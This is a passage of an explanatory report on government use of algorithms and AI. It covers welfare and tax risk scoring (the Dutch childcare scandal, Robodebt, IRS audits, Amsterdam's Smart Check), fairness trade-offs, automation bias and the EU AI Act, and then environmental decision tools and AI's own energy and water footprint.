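However, the reply does not justify using a score before anyone has made the comparison. Asking developers for evidence first is reasonable because a trial is often affordable. The Colorado tool cost about $250,000 to develop and $15,000 a year to maintain, and to test it the county mainly had to hide the score for some families for 17 months. A good trial would also compare the tool with a simple rule, and perhaps with spending the same money on more staff.

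Some objections remain even after a successful trial. In Colorado, families often never learn that someone has reported them, so they cannot challenge a score that affected the decision. An agency could let an independent reviewer check a sample of decisions on families' behalf.

Agencies that agree to a randomised trial are also probably more careful than most. The Colorado county trained its workers not to rely on the score alone and gave them access to nearly all the information behind it. Its results are a poor guide to what happens when a government acts on a score or a calculation without such safeguards, as happened in the Dutch and Australian welfare scandals.

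## Audits and inquiries into welfare and tax systems in use

Inquiries and audits over-represent failures, since few people investigate a benefits system that works without trouble, but some harmful systems probably escape notice too. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare risk model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*). France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias either.

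### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, used a risk model to choose which benefit applications its staff should check. The model was trained on past cases, and its inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the country's data protection authority concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who checked applications with high risk scores received no explanation of the scores.

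A high score only sent the file to an official, and most of the damage came afterwards. The tax authority and the courts read the law as all-or-nothing. If a family received €10,000 in a year and had to pay €1,000 of the childcare bill itself, but could prove paying only €800, it had to repay the whole €10,000. Officials also refused an affordable payment plan to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence.

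Over six years, the authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations put families into debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The model did not select all of these families. In one early case, investigators suspected a single childcare agency and stopped payments to families who used it. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of those families. In its 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts. The highest of those courts did not abandon the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

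The model was therefore partly responsible for who came under suspicion, but much less so for what happened to them. With an unbiased model and the same reading of the law, the authority might have ruined just as many families, though fewer of them would have been migrants.

### How Robodebt created false debts

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt, a scheme that used no machine learning. The department took a person's annual income figure from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had declared while on benefits, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

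Suppose that a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. (These rules are simpler than the real ones.) Her $26,000 for the year averages out at $1,000 a fortnight:

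| While she was on benefits | True figures | Figures after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $550 | $100 |
| Overpayment per fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

With the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, she would owe $6,435 for having reported her income correctly.

Income averaging is accurate only for people whose earnings are steady. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, points out in *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours. Students' earnings are especially likely to vary within a tax year, because the tax year does not match the academic year.

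The department had used averaging before, but its staff had also examined the file, talked to the recipient and asked employers for information. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure or face a debt, according to a passage of the inquiry's report that Self-Employed Australia reprints. Someone who had lost old payslips could therefore owe money because of an unchecked calculation.

The scheme was also illegal, and the government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for demanding at least $1.7 billion from about 400,000 people, according to Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved*. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how the inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

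Most of the blame lies with the people who adopted a bad rule and kept it. An official doing the same division by hand would have produced the same false debt, but automation let the department do it on a much larger scale. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the judgment on a new settlement with the victims, calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and refers to the failure of ministers and officials to establish that it was unlawful.

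Tribunals rejected the Robodebt scheme's use of income averaging in numerous individual cases, but it stayed in place until 2019. A successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but did not change the rule. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended that agencies pass significant tribunal decisions to senior officials and that the tribunal publish them.

### How the target changes who gets a tax audit

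In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency does not record taxpayers' race. The range is wide partly because the researchers had to infer race from names and places of residence.

Much of the gap came from audits of people who claimed the earned income tax credit, which supports low-paid workers. Among these claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others. Audits related to the credit also account for much of the audit burden on poor people in general. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the audit rate for people with almost no income in 2014 was about 1.2%, or about 0.7% excluding audits that specifically checked eligibility for the credit.

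The choice of target can produce such a pattern without any reference to race or income. Suppose that the IRS can audit two of these four taxpayers:

| Taxpayer | Chance of an error | Tax owed if there is one | Expected amount recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner who claims the credit | 60% | $2,000 | $1,200 |
| Cook who claims the credit | 50% | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Shop owner | 30% | $20,000 | $6,000 |
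| Investor | 20% | $50,000 | $10,000 |

Using the same predictions, the IRS could choose audits by the chance of finding an error or by the amount of unpaid tax. If it chose by the chance of error, it would audit a cleaner and a cook and expect to recover $2,700. Choosing by the amount of unpaid tax would lead it to audit a shop owner and an investor instead, with an expected recovery of $16,000.

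When Elzayn and colleagues simulated selecting tax credit claimants for audit by total unpaid tax, Black taxpayers did not face higher audit rates. Their rates tended to rise when the simulations targeted only wrongly claimed credits or tried to avoid audits that found nothing. In the simulations in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, predicting the amount of unpaid tax instead of the chance of an error moved audits towards high earners and raised more revenue. More flexible machine learning models that predicted only the chance of an error made the distribution worse by moving audits from high earners to people on middle incomes.

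The best argument for auditing low earners is that their audits cost less. Suppose the IRS can recover $1,200 from a cleaner by sending a letter that costs $50, and $10,000 from an investor through an audit that takes $2,000 of staff time. The cleaner's audit brings in $24 for each dollar spent, and the investor's brings in $5. An agency with a small budget could therefore raise more by sending many letters to poor people. Whether it should is a question of fairness that can't be settled with an audit model, but legislators could reduce the conflict between fairness and revenue by funding more audits of complicated returns.

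### Amsterdam's attempt to do it right

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures when it began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Caseworkers already referred applications they found suspicious to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted the model to refer fewer people and find more genuine errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

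The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information, such as applicants' assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a model type whose scores staff could explain. The model's target was still a proxy, because "worth investigating" depended on earlier investigators' judgement, and the city admitted that this label was subjective.

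The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents people on benefits, objected, which led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the committee asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and the elected council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

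The first large test used real applications but had no consequences for applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they tended to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women more often.

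To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western nationality. They did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

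In 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers referred only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher threshold would have solved this problem. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 15% of them all, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 22% about one time in ten, but chance would be an unlikely explanation if the model wrongly flagged 30%.

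The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Stopping was reasonable because the model had failed at both of its aims. But the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry is also out of date. It lists the model as out of use but still states that it treats most groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff, claims that the pilot later contradicted.

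### Why fairness measures conflict

Amsterdam had to choose what to equalise. It chose the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports calculated this and three other measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
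| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The model treated Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because its flags against them were more likely to be wrong.

Such conflicts arise when groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of applications that really contain errors. Suppose that a model catches 80% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 20% of correct ones, in both of these groups:

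| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty applications | 50 | 20 |
| Faulty applications flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Correct applications flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Flags that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much less reliable in group B. To make B's flags 80% reliable while still catching 16 faulty applications, the model could wrongly flag only 4 correct ones. That is 5% of B's 80 correct applications, compared with 20% in group A, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

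Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If *p* is a group's base rate, *c* the share of faulty applications that the model catches and *r* the share of flags that are right, then

share of correct applications flagged = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* × *c*.

If *c* and *r* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, the left side must differ too, unless the model's flags are always right. The figures for Amsterdam imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for others in the data behind the table, so the city's model could not have satisfied every measure.

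Lighthouse Reports goes too far in claiming that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. The mathematics rules out equality on all measures at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. The base rates of mistakes in each group may also be wrong, since they come from investigators' judgements. If investigators looked harder for mistakes by migrants, the higher base rate for migrants would partly reflect the investigators' bias.

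Correcting one group's treatment can also harm another. After the city adjusted for nationality, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

### Whether people catch the mistakes

Governments often promise that an official will check the software's output. Some of the best evidence that this can work comes from screeners using Allegheny County's child-protection score. For a time, a technical fault gave the model wrong data, so some scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and found that screeners had been less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. The screeners did not know about the fault, and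 they showed this pattern even when overriding the score required a supervisor's approval.

Screeners in the county also reduced racial gaps. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates of Black and white children. The gap in the screeners' actual decisions was 9 points.

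Experts in other fields have done much worse when given wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

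Over-reliance on advice may not be specific to machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports Dutch experiments in which people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert.

The Allegheny screeners heard the caller's allegations, which the model did not use, so they had their own reasons to doubt a score. Dutch officials who saw a high score with no explanation had less information to judge it by. But the radiologists could see the scans and still followed bad suggestions, so access to the evidence is not enough to prevent errors. An agency could test its own staff by planting a few wrong scores in training exercises and counting how many they catch.

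### What the law requires

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke those benefits. The European Commission's guidance in *Essential Services* includes in this category AI that flags benefit applications for investigation, even if a person then takes over. This would cover Smart Check. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the guidelines as a draft, so the details could change.

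High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight, and public authorities must assess how the systems affect fundamental rights. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems. A system that an authority already uses by that date need not comply until 2 August 2030, unless its design changes significantly first.

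The same regulation makes it easier to test for bias. To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, an agency usually needs data on ethnicity, which European law strictly protects. Agencies that use AI may now process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards that include deleting it afterwards. But the new permission does not require them to test, so an agency in Rotterdam's position could still leave its model unexamined.

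According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the duty of human oversight includes helping staff stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may do little to help an official who has a heavy caseload and no explanation of the score. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

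The Act would also not cover some of the failures described here. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so income averaging would probably not count as AI. The preamble also keeps tax authorities' administrative proceedings out of the high-risk category for law enforcement, so most software for choosing tax audits falls outside that category.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed rules for automated decisions, whether or not they involve AI. It recommended that Australia consider a common legal framework and a body with the power to audit such systems for fairness. Agencies would have to tell people in plain language how the automation works, give them a clear way to seek review, and make the underlying rules available to independent experts. An expert who saw the averaging rule in 2015 could have found the fault by testing it on one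 person with uneven earnings.

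## Decision support for environmental policy, and AI's own footprint

Environmental agencies cannot protect every habitat or inspect every polluter, and some now use machine learning to decide where to start. The choice of target matters as much here as it did for tax audits. A good list of sites helps the environment only if someone acts on it, so the best evidence comes from tools that changed what people did and what happened afterwards.

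### Choosing which areas to protect

CAPTAIN is a program that uses reinforcement learning to choose which areas to protect. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) compares it with Marxan, the most widely used conservation planning software. Marxan normally looks for the cheapest set of areas that meets a target, such as covering 10% of every species' range. CAPTAIN is trained to minimize species loss on a fixed budget, and it can add areas over time as the climate and human pressure change.

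Choosing the sites with the most species can waste money. If one site holds species 1 to 6, a second holds species 1 to 5 and a third holds species 7 to 9, protecting the first two covers only six species, while protecting the first and third covers all nine. CAPTAIN learned to look for sites that complement each other in this way.

In 250 simulated landscapes where planners spent the whole budget at once, CAPTAIN beat Marxan 64% of the time and did 9.2% better on average at preventing species loss. When both programs added one area at a time, CAPTAIN did better 77.2% of the time and its average advantage rose to 18.5%.

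Silvestro and colleagues also used real data on 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, with a budget that covered at most a tenth of the island. CAPTAIN protected at least 10% of every species' range in 68% of its runs, while Marxan did so in at most 2%. The test measured how much of each range fell inside the chosen areas, not whether trees survived. CAPTAIN's developers ran the comparison themselves, and they had to add a budget limit to Marxan, which suited CAPTAIN's approach.

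With a badly chosen objective, CAPTAIN was worse than random selection at preventing species loss. When researchers rewarded it for the amount of land protected, it bought the cheapest land, protecting 27.6% more land but losing 13.6% more species than random selection did. Governments often set similar area targets. For example, 196 countries have agreed to have at least 30% of degraded areas under effective restoration by 2030, and they could meet much of that target by restoring cheap land with few threatened species.

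A newer version makes the trade-offs explicit. In Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, the program maximises

*a* × carbon regained + *b* × biodiversity + *c* × budget left over,

where the user chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Within the biodiversity score, a critically endangered species counts 64 times as much as one of least concern. In simulations, even a low or moderate weight on biodiversity helped threatened species a great deal and reduced the carbon captured only slightly. A government that pays for carbon alone may therefore be giving up a cheap benefit, although the simulated forests probably store carbon faster than real ones because the model ignores the age of trees.

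The program's latest test also shows how much can depend on a simple setting. Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Value*, planned protection for 583 marine species around New Zealand. The table counts the species that the simulation classed as vulnerable, endangered or critically endangered at the end:

| Plan | Threatened species |
|---|---|
| No protection | 102 |
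| Original training method, choosing 1,000 map cells at a time | 27 |
| Original training method, choosing 50 cells at a time | 11 |
| New training method, choosing 50 cells at a time | 15 |

Making smaller decisions helped more than the new training method, which mainly saved time, taking about 19 hours instead of 58. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap between 11 and 15 may mean little. The researchers also tried to train the program to handle bad outcomes, but ten different random disturbances left every plan's result unchanged. The simulated ocean was too mild to test whether a plan would hold up in a bad future. The simulation also left out the legal and political work of protecting a recommended cell.

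### Which polluters to inspect

Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, predicted which US facilities would fail a water-pollution inspection and estimated that sending inspectors to the riskiest ones could uncover over seven times as many violations. According to SIEPR's *Innovations environmental compliance*, a Stanford policy brief, the same work could double the number. The lower figure is more realistic because it assumes that states keep their own inspection budgets and that every facility keeps some chance of an inspection, so that no owner can pollute freely knowing inspectors will never come.

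These estimates came from past records, which can mislead because agencies have records mainly for the sites they chose to visit. The records for a model of hazardous waste violations covered only about 2% of sites. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?* describes a national field test that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a team of researchers ran because of this problem. The test compared inspections at sites chosen by the model with inspections at sites chosen by the EPA.

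The researchers had predicted that the model would raise the share of inspections that found severe violations by 46%. In the field, the increase was 79%. If the EPA's choices uncovered severe violations at 10 of every 100 sites, the model's would uncover them at about 18. The E&E Lab, the University of Chicago group that worked on the model, puts the increase at 82% and says that inspections cost no more and that the EPA decided to use the model nationwide.

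This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but it only measures how many violations inspectors found. The benefit to people nearby depends on whether owners then clean up. Better targeting also does not add inspectors. According to E&E News' *Watchdog*, the EPA and the states inspected 5,499 of 6,827 large producers of hazardous waste between 2020 and 2024, and found violations at 4,661 of them. Since 85% of inspected sites had some violation, the model is useful mainly for finding severe violations. It cannot help people living near the 1,328 sites that inspectors did not visit.

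Staff may also ignore the model. In Senegal, tax inspectors often ignored audits selected by a formula. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* proposes a randomised trial to test whether air-pollution inspectors use a similar model's predictions.

### Who lives with the pollution that inspectors miss

The EPA set out to halve the share of facilities in serious breach of their water permits. That goal gives a plant slightly above the threshold the same importance as one far above it. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, compared models that ranked facilities by the chance of a serious breach and by the predicted amount of excess pollution:

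| | Ranked by chance of a breach | Ranked by excess pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen facilities in serious breach | 97% | 87% |
| Average excess, on the researchers' scale | 116 | 210 |
| Average minority share of local residents | 16.7% | 19% |
| Typical residents per square mile nearby | About 400 | Nearly 700 |

An agency could therefore get closer to its official goal while leaving worse pollution in denser areas with more minority residents. Near the two sets of facilities, the minority share differed by only about 2 percentage points, and average incomes were similar. Excess pollution is also an imperfect target, because the same percentage over the limit can do more harm in one river than in another.

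The EPA's choice of which facilities to include in its initiative, made without an algorithm, also affected who was protected. The initiative initially covered facilities with individual permits but not those under general permits, each of which covers many similar sites. Because states use the two kinds differently, the initiative left out 42% of sewage treatment plants. Minorities made up an average of 24% of the population around facilities with general permits, compared with 17% around the smaller facilities that the initiative had added.

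### Which climate policies cut emissions

Chatbots did no better than chance at predicting how climate policies combine, but records of past policies can provide evidence. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries between 1998 and 2022. They used machine learning to find sudden falls in emissions that the economy, population, weather and trends in similar countries could not explain, then looked for policies introduced or tightened around the same time. This reverses the usual method, which starts with a policy and looks for its effect.

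They found 69 such falls, averaging 19.4%, and matched 63 of them to at least one policy. Most matches involved several policies. For example, bans and phase-outs in the buildings sector were associated with falls of about 32% when governments combined them with other measures, but only 13% on their own. Taxes and carbon prices were the main exception, as their effects were about as large alone as in combination.

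The matching is weaker evidence than it looks, because the countries adopted so many policies. If 1,500 policies were spread evenly over 41 countries and four sectors, and timed at random over 25 years, each sector in each country would average about 1.8 policies per five-year window, and about 84% of windows would contain at least one. The researchers matched 91% of the falls. Real policies come in clusters, which would lower the 84%, but many matches could still be coincidences. Other evidence supports the best cases. For example, Britain's power emissions fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the government set a minimum carbon price, and several earlier studies had linked the two.

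Even that kind of support needs care. In *The power of carbon pricing*, Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) re-examined a review of carbon prices that Stechemesser and colleagues cite. Only nine schemes still counted as effective under stricter statistical criteria, eight in China and one in the US. Most carbon prices are so low that their effects are hard to distinguish from noise, so this result doesn't show that the other schemes had no effect.

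The analysis also does not show that more than 1,400 policies failed. Michael Grubb of University College London points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies* that the method misses thousands of smaller efforts and their cumulative effect. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics cites Britain's 2008 Climate Change Act, which set up carbon budgets without causing a sudden fall in emissions. Arvanitopoulos and colleagues found in 2026 that long-term targets of this kind make national climate policies more effective.

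A minister could use these findings to shortlist combinations to investigate, but not to predict what a particular mix will do in another country, a use Stechemesser and colleagues warn against.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

A farmer who depends on rain can lose a crop by sowing just before a dry spell. Suppose sowing now earns $100 if the rain continues and loses $40 if it stops, while waiting earns $70 either way. Sowing now earns more on average only if the chance of continued rain is above about 79%. A farmer who thinks the chance is 85% will sow. If a reliable forecast puts it at 50%, the farmer can wait and earn $70 instead of the average of $30 from sowing now.

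In 2025, India's government sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38.8 million farmers in 13 states by text message. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) explains that researchers judged the models on whether they could predict, weeks ahead, when the rain that matters for farming would start. The forecasts captured an unusual pause of several weeks in the monsoon's progress.

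India's Press Information Bureau reports that 31–52% of surveyed farmers changed when they sowed or how they prepared their land. Call centres conducted the survey in two states, Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. The percentages therefore don't necessarily apply to all 38.8 million recipients. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many farmers would have changed their plans anyway when the rain stalled.

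The University of Chicago, which worked with the ministry, says a study found that early forecasts "nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes", a surprisingly large effect. The university's Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative describes an experiment in the state of Telangana more modestly, saying it produced substantial savings and averted losses. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers’ access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* summarises earlier research in which farmers who received unfavourable forecasts planted less land to limit their losses. These farmers benefit mainly by losing less, so the gain should vary greatly from year to year.

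The Telangana experiment makes it plausible that the 2025 messages helped, but it did not test them. Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* reports plans to expand the scheme in 2026. If officials added new districts in random order, researchers could compare harvests and incomes in those districts with those in districts still waiting. They should also check whether poorer farmers gain less, since farmers who cannot afford different seed have fewer ways to respond to a warning.

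### Satellite alerts for deforestation

There is better evidence that deforestation alerts have an environmental effect. In 2021, the political scientist Tara Slough and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 76 Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon. Software detected lost tree cover in satellite images, and in about half of the communities the programme trained and paid residents to patrol the flagged places. Tree loss in those communities was about half that in the others in the first year and about a fifth lower in the second, though the estimates are imprecise.

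The programme combined alerts with training and pay, so the trial cannot show how much the software contributed. In a second 2021 study, covering 22 tropical countries, Fanny Moffette and colleagues linked subscriptions to free alerts with an 18% lower chance of deforestation in Africa but found no clear effect elsewhere. Alerts probably help most where someone nearby has the authority and money to stop the cutting.

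### AI's electricity, water and emissions

Most of the tools described so far are small. If the computer that trained CAPTAIN for New Zealand drew 1 kilowatt, its 58-hour run used 58 kWh, roughly what an average American home uses in two days. Large language models and the data centres that run them account for far more of AI's footprint.

In its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and expected them to use about 945 by 2030. Generating their electricity emitted about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which the IEA expected to reach 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew faster. These figures cover everything data centres do, including storing photos and streaming video, so AI accounts for only part of them.

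AI's environmental footprint also extends beyond electricity. Galaz and colleagues point out that data centres use water directly for cooling and indirectly through the power stations that supply them, sometimes in areas already short of water. Discarded processors and servers can release lead, mercury and cadmium into soil and water.

The possible savings are larger than these emissions. Nicholas Stern and colleagues estimated in *Green and intelligent* (2025) that AI could cut emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They concluded that this would outweigh the emissions from all data centres. The IEA's scenario of widespread adoption gives a smaller saving, equal to about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035.

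Both figures describe what could happen if people widely adopted the right applications. The IEA warned that there was no momentum towards this and that the overall effect could be marginal. Such comparisons can also count savings from quite different software as savings from chatbots. A small model that balances a power grid may well cut emissions, but that does not justify the electricity that a data centre uses to generate videos.

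### What the net effect depends on

A rough formula for AI's net saving is

potential saving × adoption × (1 − rebound) − AI's own emissions − extra fossil fuel emissions.

Rebound is the share of a saving that people cancel out by using more. If AI cuts a car's fuel use per mile by 20% and its owner then drives 10% further, total fuel use falls by only 12%, a rebound of 40%. The table uses a potential saving of 4 billion tonnes a year, within Stern's range, with invented values for the rest:

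| Adoption | Rebound | AI's own emissions | Extra fossil fuel emissions | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

AI could cut emissions by billions of tonnes or add to them, depending mostly on whether governments and companies use it where it helps. A carbon price would encourage useful applications and limit the rebound by making extra driving more expensive.

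Estimates of AI's footprint that count only data centres leave out emissions from the fossil fuels that AI helps companies produce. In 2019, Microsoft said its cloud and data tools could help ExxonMobil produce up to 50,000 more barrels a day in the Permian Basin, an oil field in Texas and New Mexico. Burning that much oil would release about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The net increase would be smaller, because extra oil lowers the price and leads some other producers to pump less. The same tools can also help find methane leaks, so their effect on emissions depends partly on how the company uses them.

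### Who gains and who pays

Countries with few records may benefit least from these tools. *An African perspective to biodiversity conservation in the twenty-first century* cites a global assessment of reptiles in which Central Africa had the largest gaps in data. If a forest has few recorded species because nobody has looked, software may rank it as unimportant. South Africa was the only African country in the analysis by Stechemesser and colleagues, so its policy lessons come almost entirely from outside Africa.

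In CAPTAIN's simulations, protection guided by repeated surveys with the kinds of errors volunteers make saved 24.9% more species than random protection. The gain was 26% with repeated expert surveys and 20% with a single perfect survey at the start. A country with little money might therefore do better to pay for regular volunteer surveys than for one expensive study.

A lack of computing power is less of an obstacle when another country has already trained the model. India's monsoon forecasts drew on a system from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and AI weather models need much less computing power to run than conventional ones. The government still needed over a century of local rainfall records and a way to reach farmers by phone.

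Data centres burden some places much more than others. They use 1.5% of the world's electricity, but in Ireland they used about 22% of metered electricity in 2024. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI powered a data centre partly with gas turbines near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that already had heavy industrial pollution. Residents breathe the exhaust from a centre whose users are spread around the world. A global cut in emissions would not compensate them, so local permits need to limit air pollution and water use whatever AI's net effect on the climate.
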